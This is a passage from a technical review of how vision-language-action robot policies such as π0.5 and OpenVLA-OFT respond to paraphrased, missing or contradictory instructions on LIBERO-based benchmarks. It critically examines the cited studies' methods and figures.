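Karnik and colleagues hypothesise that 3D-Diffuser's performance fell further on RLBench than on CALVIN because RLBench's instructions come from templates, while people wrote CALVIN's. This fits the argument that training on narrow wording leaves a policy's response to other wording undetermined. In the same paragraph, they also state that training on templated instructions hinders generalisation, but the comparison does not establish this because the benchmarks differ in several other ways.

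RLBench has three to six wordings per task, compared with 11 to 12 in CALVIN. The larger drop on RLBench could therefore come from having fewer wordings, regardless of whether people or templates produced them. If so, a dozen templated wordings might work better than three written by people.

RLBench also includes tasks that leave little room for error, such as closing a jar and placing an object onto a square peg. If an unfamiliar instruction embedding shifted the arm's path slightly, the robot might still push a CALVIN block far enough to succeed but miss the RLBench peg. A shift of the same size would then cause more failures on RLBench.

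Rewording may also have removed necessary information from some RLBench instructions. In one example, the training instruction is to put the lid on "the white jar", while ERT's version is only "Grip the jar lid and apply force to close it firmly". If the scene contains another jar, the robot can't tell from the new instruction which one to close. But with two jars, a guess would be right about half the time, so missing details of this kind would not by themselves reduce success to 3%.

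Only the CALVIN instructions went through feedback rounds guided by failures, but RLBench still had the larger drop. A more aggressive search therefore can't explain RLBench's larger drop, which is evidence of a real difference between the benchmarks.

Other results suggest that templates don't have to be this damaging. Hill and colleagues' best agent, trained only on templates, still completed 70% of human-worded requests to put objects somewhere. That task was simpler, but templated training sentences alone probably don't explain a fall to 3%.

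Researchers could separate these causes within CALVIN, because its software attaches sentences to existing recordings. They could train one copy of 3D-Diffuser with a dozen human wordings per task, another with a dozen templated wordings, and a third with three human wordings. All three would learn from the same arm movements, and researchers could then test them on the same checked set of paraphrases.

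### A larger model and a Coke can

3D-Diffuser and GR-1 are small by current standards, so Karnik and colleagues also tested OpenVLA, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters. The task was to pick up a Coke can from a table in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes resemble those in OpenVLA's training videos.

SimplerEnv provides one instruction for this task, "Pick the opened Coke can." With it, OpenVLA succeeded from 76% of 25 starting positions. ERT then generated four instructions for each position, without feedback from failures. With these, OpenVLA's success rate fell to 30.8%, averaged over five random seeds, even though the policy contains a large pretrained language model.

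Karnik and colleagues found no clear pattern in which instructions failed. One reason may be that they paired each instruction with a single starting position. OpenVLA failed from six positions even with the original wording, so a failure on a reworded instruction may have had nothing to do with the wording.

The new instructions also vary in what they ask for. The test requires the robot to pick up the can, but of ten instructions that the researchers print, four ask it only to grasp, grip or reach for the can. The other six clearly ask it to lift or pick up the can, and OpenVLA succeeded on two of them.

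## Does the policy use the instruction at all?

The policies that Karnik and colleagues tested did worse when the wording changed, so the instruction must have affected their behavior. On LIBERO, some VLAs score almost as well with paraphrases as with the original sentences. They may understand the paraphrases, but a policy can also succeed without using the instruction when the scene alone identifies the task. Three of the four commonly used LIBERO suites consist almost entirely of such scenes.

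### Why the picture can be enough

In LIBERO-Object, a robot puts a named grocery item, such as butter or salad dressing, into a basket. Each of the ten tasks has its own arrangement of items, so a policy can learn one movement per arrangement without using the name.

*LangForce* explains this with Bayes' rule, where *v* is the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action:

π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = *p*(*a* | *v*) × *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) / *p*(ℓ | *v*)

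The fraction adjusts the vision-only probability, *p*(*a* | *v*), for the instruction. Its numerator is the probability of the instruction given the image and the action, and its denominator is the probability of the instruction given only the image.

Suppose that a scene with a cabinet always came with "open the cabinet" in training. The image alone then identifies the instruction, so the top and bottom are both close to 1, and the instruction changes almost nothing:

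π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) ≈ *p*(*a* | *v*)

In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share a starting state, so the bottom of the fraction is 1/10 if the tasks are equally common. The top is close to 1 once the arm is clearly turning the stove's knob. The fraction is then about 10, so the instruction to turn on the stove makes this movement about ten times as likely as it would be from the image alone.

*LangForce* also puts the point in terms of information:

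*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the image is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given the image alone. It is zero in the cabinet scene and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in LIBERO-Goal.

The equations describe only the training data, so *LangForce* goes too far in concluding that scenes like the cabinet one prevent a policy from learning to depend on language. If someone asks the robot to dust the cabinet, an instruction that never occurred with that scene in training, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. A policy that learned to use instructions in other scenes could in principle use them here too, although Xie and Alanwar's policy did not.

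### Removing the instruction

To test how well a policy can perform from images alone, *LangForce* trained a VLA without instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead took three VLAs trained with instructions and removed the instruction only during testing. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, is a faster version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements.

| Policy | Instruction missing from | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
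|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LangForce*'s model | training and test | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | test only | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | test only | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | test only | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

The last three policies average between 94% and 97% across the four suites when given their instructions. Without instructions, three of the four policies score almost exactly 10% on LIBERO-Goal, as a policy would if it did the same task every time.

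Training a policy without instructions shows how much of a benchmark it could complete from images, while removing instructions only at test time shows how much a normally trained policy depends on receiving one. Given an empty instruction at test time, π0 completed only about a quarter of its LIBERO-Object trials. The first row shows that images are enough for nearly all of them, so π0 had relied on its instruction in some way. But an empty instruction is also an unfamiliar input, so a policy can fail on it without having understood the full sentence.

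In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, *LangForce*'s model had an average success rate of 44.6% over 24 tasks without instructions and 47.8% with them. The differences on individual tasks were much larger. With instructions, success rose from 26% to 60% on moving an object from a plate to a bowl, but fell from 70% to 46% on putting a bottle in a cabinet. Each task had only 50 trials, so some of this variation is chance.

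*LangForce* also reports that a model trained on Bridge without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for one trained with them. The paper treats these losses as comparable and as a sign of visual shortcuts even in varied household scenes. But the first loss is about 60% higher, which suggests that the instructions supplied considerable information. In SimplerEnv, the model without instructions almost never succeeded. *LangForce* attributes this to overfitting to how the Bridge recordings look, but a model trained on the same recordings with instructions succeeded in more than half of its trials, so much of the failure probably came from not knowing the task.

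### Paraphrases that make little difference

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote three paraphrases of the instruction for each LIBERO task and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 trials per task. The paraphrases mostly did not hurt performance. On LIBERO-Goal, the three policies scored 98%, 93% and 97% with the paraphrases, compared with 98%, 92% and 97% with the original wording.

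The researchers argue that this robustness is an illusion. In one LIBERO-Object scene, they told a policy to "grab" the salad dressing and "set" it in the basket instead of picking it up and placing it there, and it succeeded. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. They give no success rate for this single-task example, but it is consistent with OpenVLA-OFT's 98.2% success rate on the same suite with no instruction.

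The argument doesn't work for LIBERO-Goal, where these policies completed more than nine in ten tasks when given sentences they had not trained on. They must have used the words to connect at least these paraphrases with the right tasks. This rules out lookup by exact sentence, but replacing "pick up" with "grab" is a mild change, so the policies could still be using a looser form of lookup.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used more demanding rewordings in *LIBERO-Plus*. A language model added irrelevant context, changed how the sentence framed the goal, or replaced names with descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. Across ten models, success fell by 14.0 to 49.7 points. The average fall of 25.3 points was the second smallest among seven kinds of disturbance, which also included moving the camera and changing the lighting.

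Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for OpenVLA-OFT's fairly small loss of 15.6 points. The model might generalise well across wordings, match a few keywords, or neglect language. They thought keyword matching unlikely because the model also coped with descriptions that replaced the usual names, and they settled on neglect. They write in their abstract that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but a policy that did so would lose nothing when the wording changed.

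An average over the four suites can also hide a severe problem with wording. Fei and colleagues generated equal numbers of tests from each suite. If a policy succeeded every time under the original wording, ignored the instruction in Spatial, Object and Long, and failed every reworded instruction in Goal, its average would fall by 25 points, almost exactly the fall they report. That policy would depend completely on familiar wording wherever it needed the instruction. Moderate losses in every suite could produce the same average, so no one can call the loss small without seeing the scores for each suite.

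Fei and colleagues also replaced the instruction with an empty one and report that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell substantially only on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Fang and colleagues, who found that the model's success rate was still 85.0% on Long but fell to 10.0% on Goal. Fang and colleagues' results fit the benchmark's design much better.

Jiang and colleagues found that giving policies random sentences lowered their success, which is further evidence that policies don't ignore the instruction completely. Swapping nouns had the largest effect on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the nouns most.

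### Asking for a different task

A more direct test of whether a policy ignores its instruction is to change the instruction but keep the scene the same. In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues did this in LIBERO-Object scenes by changing the requested item, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots usually fetched the original item.

LIBERO-PRO also tested its three policies on a set of changed tasks, where their average success rates were between 0% and 1%. These results are weaker evidence about whether the policies use the instruction, because the objects in the scene changed too. OpenVLA and π0 also scored 0% in most suites when the instruction stayed the same and the objects were moved, so they might have failed a new task even if they had understood the request.

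Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, keeps the layouts closer to those in training. Some of its 50 new tasks involve objects that were only in the background during training or didn't appear in fine-tuning at all. The researchers recorded separately whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They recorded the same two things for the task paired with the scene in training.

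| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The completion rates for the old tasks are the most informative figures. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the old task in more than three-quarters of trials, whereas a robot that merely lacked the skill for the new task would fumble or stop.

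Some policies neglected the instruction more than others. In the spatial part of the benchmark, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 6.8%. This matches the earlier test, in which π0 lost most of its success on LIBERO-Spatial without an instruction and OpenVLA-OFT lost little.

Fang and colleagues then removed the old object from these spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. Averaged over the three policies, the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies could therefore do more of the new tasks than their first scores suggested. Some of the increase in touches may be accidental, because a robot is more likely to touch the right object when there are fewer to touch.

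*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to LIBERO's existing scenes and groups them by which part of the instruction changed. π0.5 completed 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed | New tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| The description that picks out one of several similar objects | 5 | 11.0% |
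| The action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5's success rate on individual object changes ranged from 0% to 80%, but it failed all 260 trials in which only the destination changed. Hou and Zhao infer from this that the policy neglects the destination most. The gap may also be partly due to the movements required, not how the policy uses language. When only the object changes, the robot can still end with the familiar movement to the usual plate, but a new destination requires a different ending. Hou and Zhao report only completed tasks, so their figures can't separate the two causes.

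### Instructions that don't fit the scene

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, changed instructions so that no correct action existed. In their benchmark, ICBench, an instruction might name a "white bowl" when the only bowls are black, give the destination a false colour, do both, or replace a preposition, as in putting a wine bottle "under" a cabinet. They measured how often π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task on three task suites. The rate was at least 90% in 31 of the 36 combinations of policy, suite and kind of change. The lowest rate was 76.4%, for π0 with changed prepositions on LIBERO-Goal.

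Picking up a black bowl when the instruction asks for a white one has been called "linguistic blindness", but a person might well do the same in a room with only black bowls. The policy's failure to respond to changed prepositions is stronger evidence that it ignores the instruction, because "under the cabinet" is a different place from the one in the original instruction.

The high scores on LIBERO-Goal also don't fit blindness, because the policies must have been using the unchanged parts of the instructions, such as "wine bottle" and "cabinet". They then did the known task that matched those words, and the preposition made little difference. A policy that uses the instruction to pick the closest task from a fixed list would behave this way. Paraphrases test whether such a policy still finds the right task when the wording changes. ICBench keeps most of the words but changes the meaning,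 to test whether the policy detects the difference.

### Strengthening the instruction's effect

If a policy still responds weakly to its instruction, developers can amplify the response without retraining it. Fang and colleagues calculate one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the action predicted from the image alone, *a*₁ is the action predicted with the instruction as well, and ω sets the strength of the instruction's effect. If *a*₀ moves the arm 2 centimetres right and *a*₁ moves it 1 centimetre left, setting ω to 1.5 moves it 2.5 centimetres left.

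This raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut completion of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2% when a separately trained vision-only model supplied *a*₀. The instruction was therefore already changing the arm's actions in a useful direction, but too weakly to override the behavior the policy had learned to associate with the scene.

*LangForce* addresses the problem with an extra training objective, which rewards internal representations of the action that make the instruction easier to predict than from the image alone. This raised success from 47.8% to 50.4% on RoboCasa and from 57.7% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv (another comparison in the paper gives the SimplerEnv baseline as 55.2%). Both benchmarks used ordinary instructions, so the scores don't show how often the model would switch to a different task in a familiar scene.

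### Several tasks in the same layout

The more obvious remedy is to stop the scene from identifying the task. Hou and Zhao used scripted movements to record demonstrations for 16 of their new tasks, then fine-tuned π0.5 on different training mixtures. All figures below are for new tasks included in the training mixture.

| Training tasks | New tasks tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 1 | 3.75% | 90% |
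| 5 new, 1 original | 5 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | 16 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | 16 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% success rate comes from ten trials, and a policy trained on one task can succeed without using the instruction. The other results are discouraging. In the last row, the policy gained about one success in 80 trials on the new tasks, while its success rate on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. Hou and Zhao see this as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs.

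LIBERO-Goal also has ten tasks in one layout, yet π0.5 completes about 97% of its trials. So sharing a scene between many instructions can't be enough to make this model fail, and something else about the new training must have contributed.

Too little training on the new tasks could account for much of the lower score, which Hou and Zhao call a dilution effect. The two mixtures with five new tasks used the same number of training steps, but the new tasks made up about 250 of 300 demonstrations in one and 250 of roughly 2,000 in the other. The policy therefore trained on each new demonstration about a seventh as often in the larger mixture. The scripted demonstrations may also have been harder to imitate, or the fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights, may have been too limited.

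Fang and colleagues had more success on a real robot. For each scene, they gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no extra demonstrations, 8 of 40 with one each, and 22 of 40 with two. Even a few exceptions can apparently weaken the link between a scene and its usual task. But the extra demonstrations also taught the robot how to perform the alternatives, so the gain doesn't come only from greater use of the instruction.

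### Which tests can reveal lookup?

A policy that matches each instruction to the closest one from training can behave just like a policy that ignores language. If someone asks for the ramekin on the plate and the closest training instruction is for the bowl on the plate, both policies will move the bowl. LIBERO-CF and LangGap can show that a policy failed to switch tasks, but finding out why requires a test without the instruction.

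| Test | A policy that ignores the instruction | A policy that looks up familiar wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or nonsense instruction, one task per scene | succeeds | may do any known task |
| Paraphrase, one task per scene (most of LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus) | succeeds | succeeds if the new sentence is close enough |
| New task in a familiar scene (LIBERO-CF, most of LangGap) | does the old task | does the task with the closest sentence, often the old one |
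| Contradictory instruction on LIBERO-Goal (part of ICBench) | succeeds about one time in ten | does the original task if enough words remain |
| Paraphrase on LIBERO-Goal | succeeds about one time in ten | succeeds near the training wording and fails further away |

The policies differ clearly only in the last two rows, both on LIBERO-Goal. LIBERO-Para's paraphrases are the better test of the two, because failure on a valid request is easier to interpret than success on an impossible one.

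A paraphrase score should be compared with the policy's score when it gets no instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measures reliance on the instruction and robustness to rewording together. Combining Fang and colleagues' scores without instructions with Zhou and colleagues' paraphrase scores gives a rough version of this for π0.5. On LIBERO-Object, the instruction raised the score by about 41 points, from 57% to 98%, and π0.5 kept 39 of those points under paraphrase. On LIBERO-Goal, the instruction added about 87 points, and π0.5 kept all of them. For this policy and these mild paraphrases, ignoring the instruction therefore can't explain the high scores on LIBERO-Goal, and any dependence on familiar wording would have to appear with sentences that differ more from the originals.

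## How well do current robot models handle paraphrases?

π0.5 completed 97% of its LIBERO-Goal trials with the mild paraphrases in LIBERO-PRO. In LIBERO-Para, which rewords the same ten tasks much more thoroughly, it completed 71.4%. Kim and colleagues tested seven VLA configurations on LIBERO-Para, and success fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. Since the ten tasks share a starting scene, the picture can't make up for an unfamiliar instruction. Most of the policies coped fairly well with new ways of expressing the action, but much less well with new names for the objects.

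### Ten tasks and 4,092 requests

LIBERO-Para changes the wording of the object and the wording of the action separately. For "turn on the stove", the changes look like this:

| Part reworded | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | added word | Turn on the gas stove |
| Object | common synonym | Turn on the cooker |
| Object | synonym that fits the context | Turn on the cooktop |
| Action | added adverb | Carefully turn on the stove |
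| Action | common synonym | Fire up the stove |
| Action | synonym that fits the context | Switch on the stove |
| Action | two steps | Go to the stove and turn it on |
| Action | subordinate clause | Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot |
| Action | statement of need | I need the stove turned on |
| Action | polite request | Could you turn on the stove? |
| Action | request for permission | May I have the stove turned on? |
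| Action | question | Is the stove heating up? |
| Action | hint | The stove is still off |

The paraphrases change the object in three ways and the action in ten. Combining each object change with each action change gives another 30 types, for a total of 43. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the new wordings, merged them into full sentences and checked the results. Most types have about 100 sentences, and each task has between 386 and 423.

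Of the 4,092 sentences, 259 reword only the object, 870 reword only the action, and 2,963 reword both. A typical test sentence therefore differs more from the training wording than "turn on the cooker" does. The benchmark also gives roughly equal weight to hints and simple synonyms, so its average doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail with ordinary users.

### Renaming the object

Each policy attempted every sentence five times. The table compares success on the original wording, on all the paraphrases, on the paraphrases that keep the object's usual name, and on those that replace it. "Gas stove" counts as keeping the name.

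| Policy | Original wording | All paraphrases | Loss | Object name kept | Object renamed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% | 25.6 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% | 51.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48.3 |
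| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% | 34.1 |
| π0.5, vision-language part frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% | 19.8 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% | 37.1 |

Even when the instruction used a new name for the object, all seven models did much better than the 10% expected from a policy that ignores its instruction, so none of them relies only on matching exact sentences.

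Averaged over the seven configurations, success was 95% with the original wording, 91% with only an adverb such as "carefully" added, and about 71% with only the object's name replaced by a synonym. When a hint also used a common synonym for the object, success was only about 30%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that current VLAs rely more on matching familiar keywords than on understanding what the words refer to. They suggest that action wording matters less because a robot at a table has few possible actions, and each object allows only some of them.

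In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and places in each instruction are also enough to identify the task without its verb. Only one instruction mentions the rack, only one mentions cream cheese, and only one mentions the stove and no other object or place. A policy could therefore ignore "turn on" and still succeed when told to "fire up the stove", so its success would not show that it knows what "fire up" means.

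CALVIN's tasks depend more on verbs, because the robot may have to lift, push or rotate the same block. The instruction to "swivel" a block almost always failed in CALVIN. A fairer comparison of verbs and nouns in LIBERO would need pairs of tasks that differ only in the action, such as opening and closing the same drawer.

The policies also differ in how much the action wording affects them. When the action was reworded but the object's name was kept, OpenVLA-OFT lost 6 to 8 points from its original score, while VLA-Adapter lost 32. The frozen version of π0.5 lost about 29 points from rewording the action, more than it lost from renaming the object.

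### More tasks, frozen weights and model size

Training OpenVLA-OFT on all 40 tasks in the four main LIBERO suites, instead of only LIBERO-Goal's ten, made almost no difference to its performance drop under paraphrase, which was 33.2 points with ten tasks and 32.4 with 40. The extra drop from renaming objects was slightly larger with 40 tasks.

This result shows the effect of adding tasks, since each task still had only one wording. The instructions for the added stove tasks also use the term "the stove", so they give the model no reason to connect "stove" with "cooktop". These tasks do teach the model to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, but the instructions describe this new skill in familiar words.

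Another possible remedy is to freeze the vision-language part, so that fine-tuning can't damage its knowledge of synonyms. Kim and colleagues tried this with π0.5, training only the smaller part that outputs actions. The frozen version did worse with both the original wording and the paraphrases.

Under paraphrase, the frozen version kept 29 of its 69 points above the 10% floor (42%), while the fully trained version kept 61 of 88 (70%), so the frozen version's lower starting score doesn't explain the difference. However, π0.5's developers had already trained the vision-language part on robot data before Kim and colleagues froze it, so it may already have lost some knowledge of language. The part that outputs actions also had to learn from the same few sentences as before.

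Larger models were not consistently better at handling paraphrases. OpenVLA-OFT (7.5 billion parameters) lost about as much performance as X-VLA (0.9 billion), and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (4.7 billion) lost the least. The smallest model, VLA-Adapter (0.6 billion), lost the most, but it was the only one with no robot training before LIBERO.

### Did the paraphrases ask for the same task?

Fifteen people compared a random sample of 205 paraphrases with the original instructions and judged whether each pair would lead to the same successful behaviour in the scene. A majority accepted 204 of the 205, and at least twelve of the fifteen accepted 183. Most of the disagreement was about suggestions, statements and other indirect requests.

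This check is much better than the one CALVIN's reworded instructions received, but the judges saw each paraphrase next to the original instruction. Someone who reads "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" beside "put the cream cheese in the bowl" can easily see the connection, but someone who hears only the question might answer yes without moving anything. A stricter check would show people the scene, the paraphrase and a list of the ten tasks, then ask them to choose the task that matches.

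Some object names are also questionable. The prompt used to get common synonyms from Gemini lists "cup" as another word for "bowl". A person could probably guess the meaning because there is no cup in the scene, but failing to make that guess is different from not knowing that a cooker is a stove.

An indirect request can also leave out information that the robot needs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, study this problem separately from unfamiliar wording. They divide a task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and calculate two ratios for an instruction:

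η = (parts the instruction mentions) / 3*K*

γ = (parts the instruction names directly) / 3*K*

Here *K* is the number of events. Putting a mug in one bin and a cup in another has two events and therefore six parts. "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" omits both destinations, so η = 4/6 ≈ 0.67. An instruction that identifies each bin only by its location in the scene mentions all six parts but names only four directly, so η = 1 and γ ≈ 0.67.

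Xu and Wu tested π0.5 and two other policies on simulated tasks, comparing natural instructions with commands that spelled out every part. The policies did relatively well when they had to use the scene to find what a phrase referred to. They did much worse when an instruction left out part of the task or described several steps collectively. Even with everything spelled out, they were more reliable when given the commands one at a time, so a failure on a long request may have little to do with its vocabulary.

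Some paraphrases in LIBERO-Para don't state an action, such as "the stove is still off", while others, such as "turn on the hob", contain all the necessary information. Questions and hints had the lowest success rates, about 48% each, but they make up only 757 of the 4,092 sentences. Leaving them out would raise the average success rate across the seven configurations from about 60% to 63%, so missing information of this kind explains little of the overall fall.

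### Giving harder paraphrases more weight

A success rate counts "carefully turn on the stove" and "turn on the range" equally, although the second is much harder for these policies. Kim and colleagues therefore propose PRIDE, a score that uses two measures of similarity to give more credit for success on paraphrases less similar to the original instruction.

Keyword similarity compares the content words, leaving out words such as "the":

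*S*_K = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*e*(*o*ᵢ), *e*(*p*ⱼ))

For each of the *n* content words *o*ᵢ in the original, the program finds the word *p*ⱼ in the paraphrase whose embedding *e* has the highest cosine similarity with the embedding of *o*ᵢ. It then averages these *n* similarities.

Structural similarity compares the grammar:

*S*_T = 1 − TED / (|*T*_O| + |*T*_P|)

*T*_O and *T*_P are tree diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another. TED is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and the denominator is the total number of nodes in both trees.

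The paraphrase distance combines the two measures:

PD = 1 − (α*S*_K + (1 − α)*S*_T)

The default value of α is 0.5, which weights them equally. PRIDE equals PD if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails.

For "turn on the range", the keyword distance (1 − *S*_K) is 0.34 and the structural distance (1 − *S*_T) is 0.38. The paraphrase distance is their average, 0.36. "Carefully turn on the stove" has a distance of only 0.06.

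The structural distance of 0.38 is surprising because "turn on the range" has the same grammar as "turn on the stove". The parser probably analyzed one of them differently, for example by treating "on the range" as a location. Parsing errors can therefore raise the score even when two sentences have the same structure.

The printed formula also can't produce the overall scores in the paper. The average distance is at most 0.42 for any of the 43 types, yet Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scores 69.2 out of 100. Kim and colleagues presumably divide the distance of the successful paraphrases by the distance of all of them:

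overall score = Σ(PD of successes) / Σ(PD of all paraphrases)

If a policy succeeded with "carefully turn on the stove" and failed with "turn on the range", its success rate would be 50%, but this score would be 0.06 / 0.42, or about 14%.

PRIDE's weighting lowers VLA-Adapter's score from 46.3 to 36.1, which means its successes were mostly on easier sentences. π0.5 falls only from 71.4 to 65.4. All seven configurations stay in the same order, so PRIDE adds detail about where each policy fails without changing which ones handle paraphrases best.

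### Did the robot do the wrong task?

To find out whether the policies had misidentified the task, Kim and colleagues analysed the path of the gripper:

1. For each policy and task, they averaged the paths from successful trials.
2. They compared every trial with this average using dynamic time warping, which matches points along two paths even if the arm moved at different speeds.
3. They set a threshold at the largest distance found among the successful trials.
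4. They classified a failure as a problem with execution if it fell within the threshold, and as a problem with planning if it fell outside.

The share of failures that fell outside the threshold ranged from 79.5% for π0.5 with its vision-language part frozen to 95.5% for OpenVLA-OFT trained only on LIBERO-Goal. Kim and colleagues conclude that when the policies failed, they had usually misidentified the task and followed a different path from the start.

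The wording must have caused most of these failures, since six of the seven configurations succeeded at least 96% of the time with the original instructions. Results for the frozen version of π0.5 also give some support to Kim and colleagues' reading. If it identified the right task in about half of its paraphrase trials and then succeeded as often as it did with the original wording (78.6% of the time), it would succeed in about 39% of all trials and fail at execution in about 11%. Kim and colleagues found similar rates, with 39.1% success and 12.5% failures near the successful path.

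But a distant path doesn't show that the robot carried out another known task, because the comparison uses only successful paths for the requested task, not those for the other nine. If someone asks the robot to put the bowl on the "cooktop", the path will be distant if the arm puts it on the plate instead, but it may also be distant if the arm moves aimlessly above the table.

The method doesn't measure when the paths separated, either. It compares them over most of the trial and ignores whether the gripper was open or closed. A robot could reach for the right bowl, fail to grip it, and then drift away for long enough to exceed the threshold. The researchers would count this as a planning failure, even though the robot had identified the right object.

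A more direct test would check all ten goals in the simulator during every trial. If the robot received a paraphrase of "put the bowl on the stove" but put the bowl on the plate, it would meet the goal of that other task. Researchers could then make a ten-by-ten table of requested and completed tasks, with an extra column for trials in which the robot completed none. Frequent success at the wrong task would be strong evidence that the policy had misidentified the instruction. If most failures fell in the extra column, the unfamiliar wording would more likely have disrupted the robot's movement.

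They could also record which object the gripper touched first, as Fang and colleagues did for counterfactual instructions, and apply the path analysis to failures under the original wording. If many of those failures also fell outside the threshold, a distant path would be weak evidence that the policy had chosen the wrong task.

### A second test of LIBERO-Para

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released policies on LIBERO-Para. Two of them, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world-action models, which use learned video prediction when learning or choosing actions. The losses below are relative to each policy's score on LIBERO-Goal.

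| Policy | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | Loss | LIBERO-Plus, language test | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 | 91.1% | close reproduction |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9% | 75.7% | 22.2 | 89.0% | awaiting verification |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 | 83.9% | followed the protocol |
| π0.5 | 97.9% | 71.3% | 26.6 | 86.0% | followed the protocol |
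| Cosmos Policy | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.4 | 89.1% | awaiting verification |
| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% | 45.3 | 67.0% | followed the protocol |

The scores for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within half a point of those from Kim and colleagues, so the original results seem easy to reproduce. Wang and colleagues accept only the three results marked "followed the protocol" for strict comparisons. Success rates for those three range from 51.2% to 74.3%.

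UnifoLM-VLA-0's score is the highest in either study, but it is provisional. If it is confirmed, a released policy can lose only about 15 points under these paraphrases. FastWAM still had trouble with paraphrases despite learning to predict video, although two world-action models are too few to support broad conclusions about the approach.

### Why did LIBERO-Plus find less sensitivity to wording?

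LIBERO-Plus (Fei et al.) concludes that VLAs tend to ignore language, while LIBERO-Para (Kim et al.) concludes that they depend heavily on particular words. OpenVLA-OFT, which both studies tested, lost 15.6 points on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus and about 33 points on those in LIBERO-Para.

The LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para results probably differ mostly because the benchmarks cover different sets of scenes. LIBERO-Plus draws on all four LIBERO suites, while LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, the one suite where the policy consistently needs the instruction to identify the task.

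Wang and colleagues ran the same six policies on LIBERO-Para and LIBERO-Plus. On average, success fell by 27.0 points from LIBERO-Goal to LIBERO-Para, but by only 13.1 points from the average of the four original suites to LIBERO-Plus's language test. If rewording lowered success by 27 points in Goal and had no effect in the other suites, the four-suite average would fall by 27/4, or about 6.8 points. This is less than 13.1, so mixing the suites could account for the whole difference between the benchmarks.

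The actual drop on LIBERO-Plus was about twice that. Either its Goal sentences were harder than LIBERO-Para's, or unfamiliar wording also caused failures in scenes where the image should have been enough to identify the task.

The sentences also differ. LIBERO-Plus adds irrelevant context to some instructions and rewrites others, while just over half of LIBERO-Para's sentences give objects new names. The two benchmarks rank the policies differently. Cosmos Policy was second of six on LIBERO-Plus's language test but fifth on LIBERO-Para, so its score depends heavily on the choice of scenes and sentences. Separate LIBERO-Plus language scores for each suite would show how much of the difference comes from the scenes.

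### Paraphrases written by people

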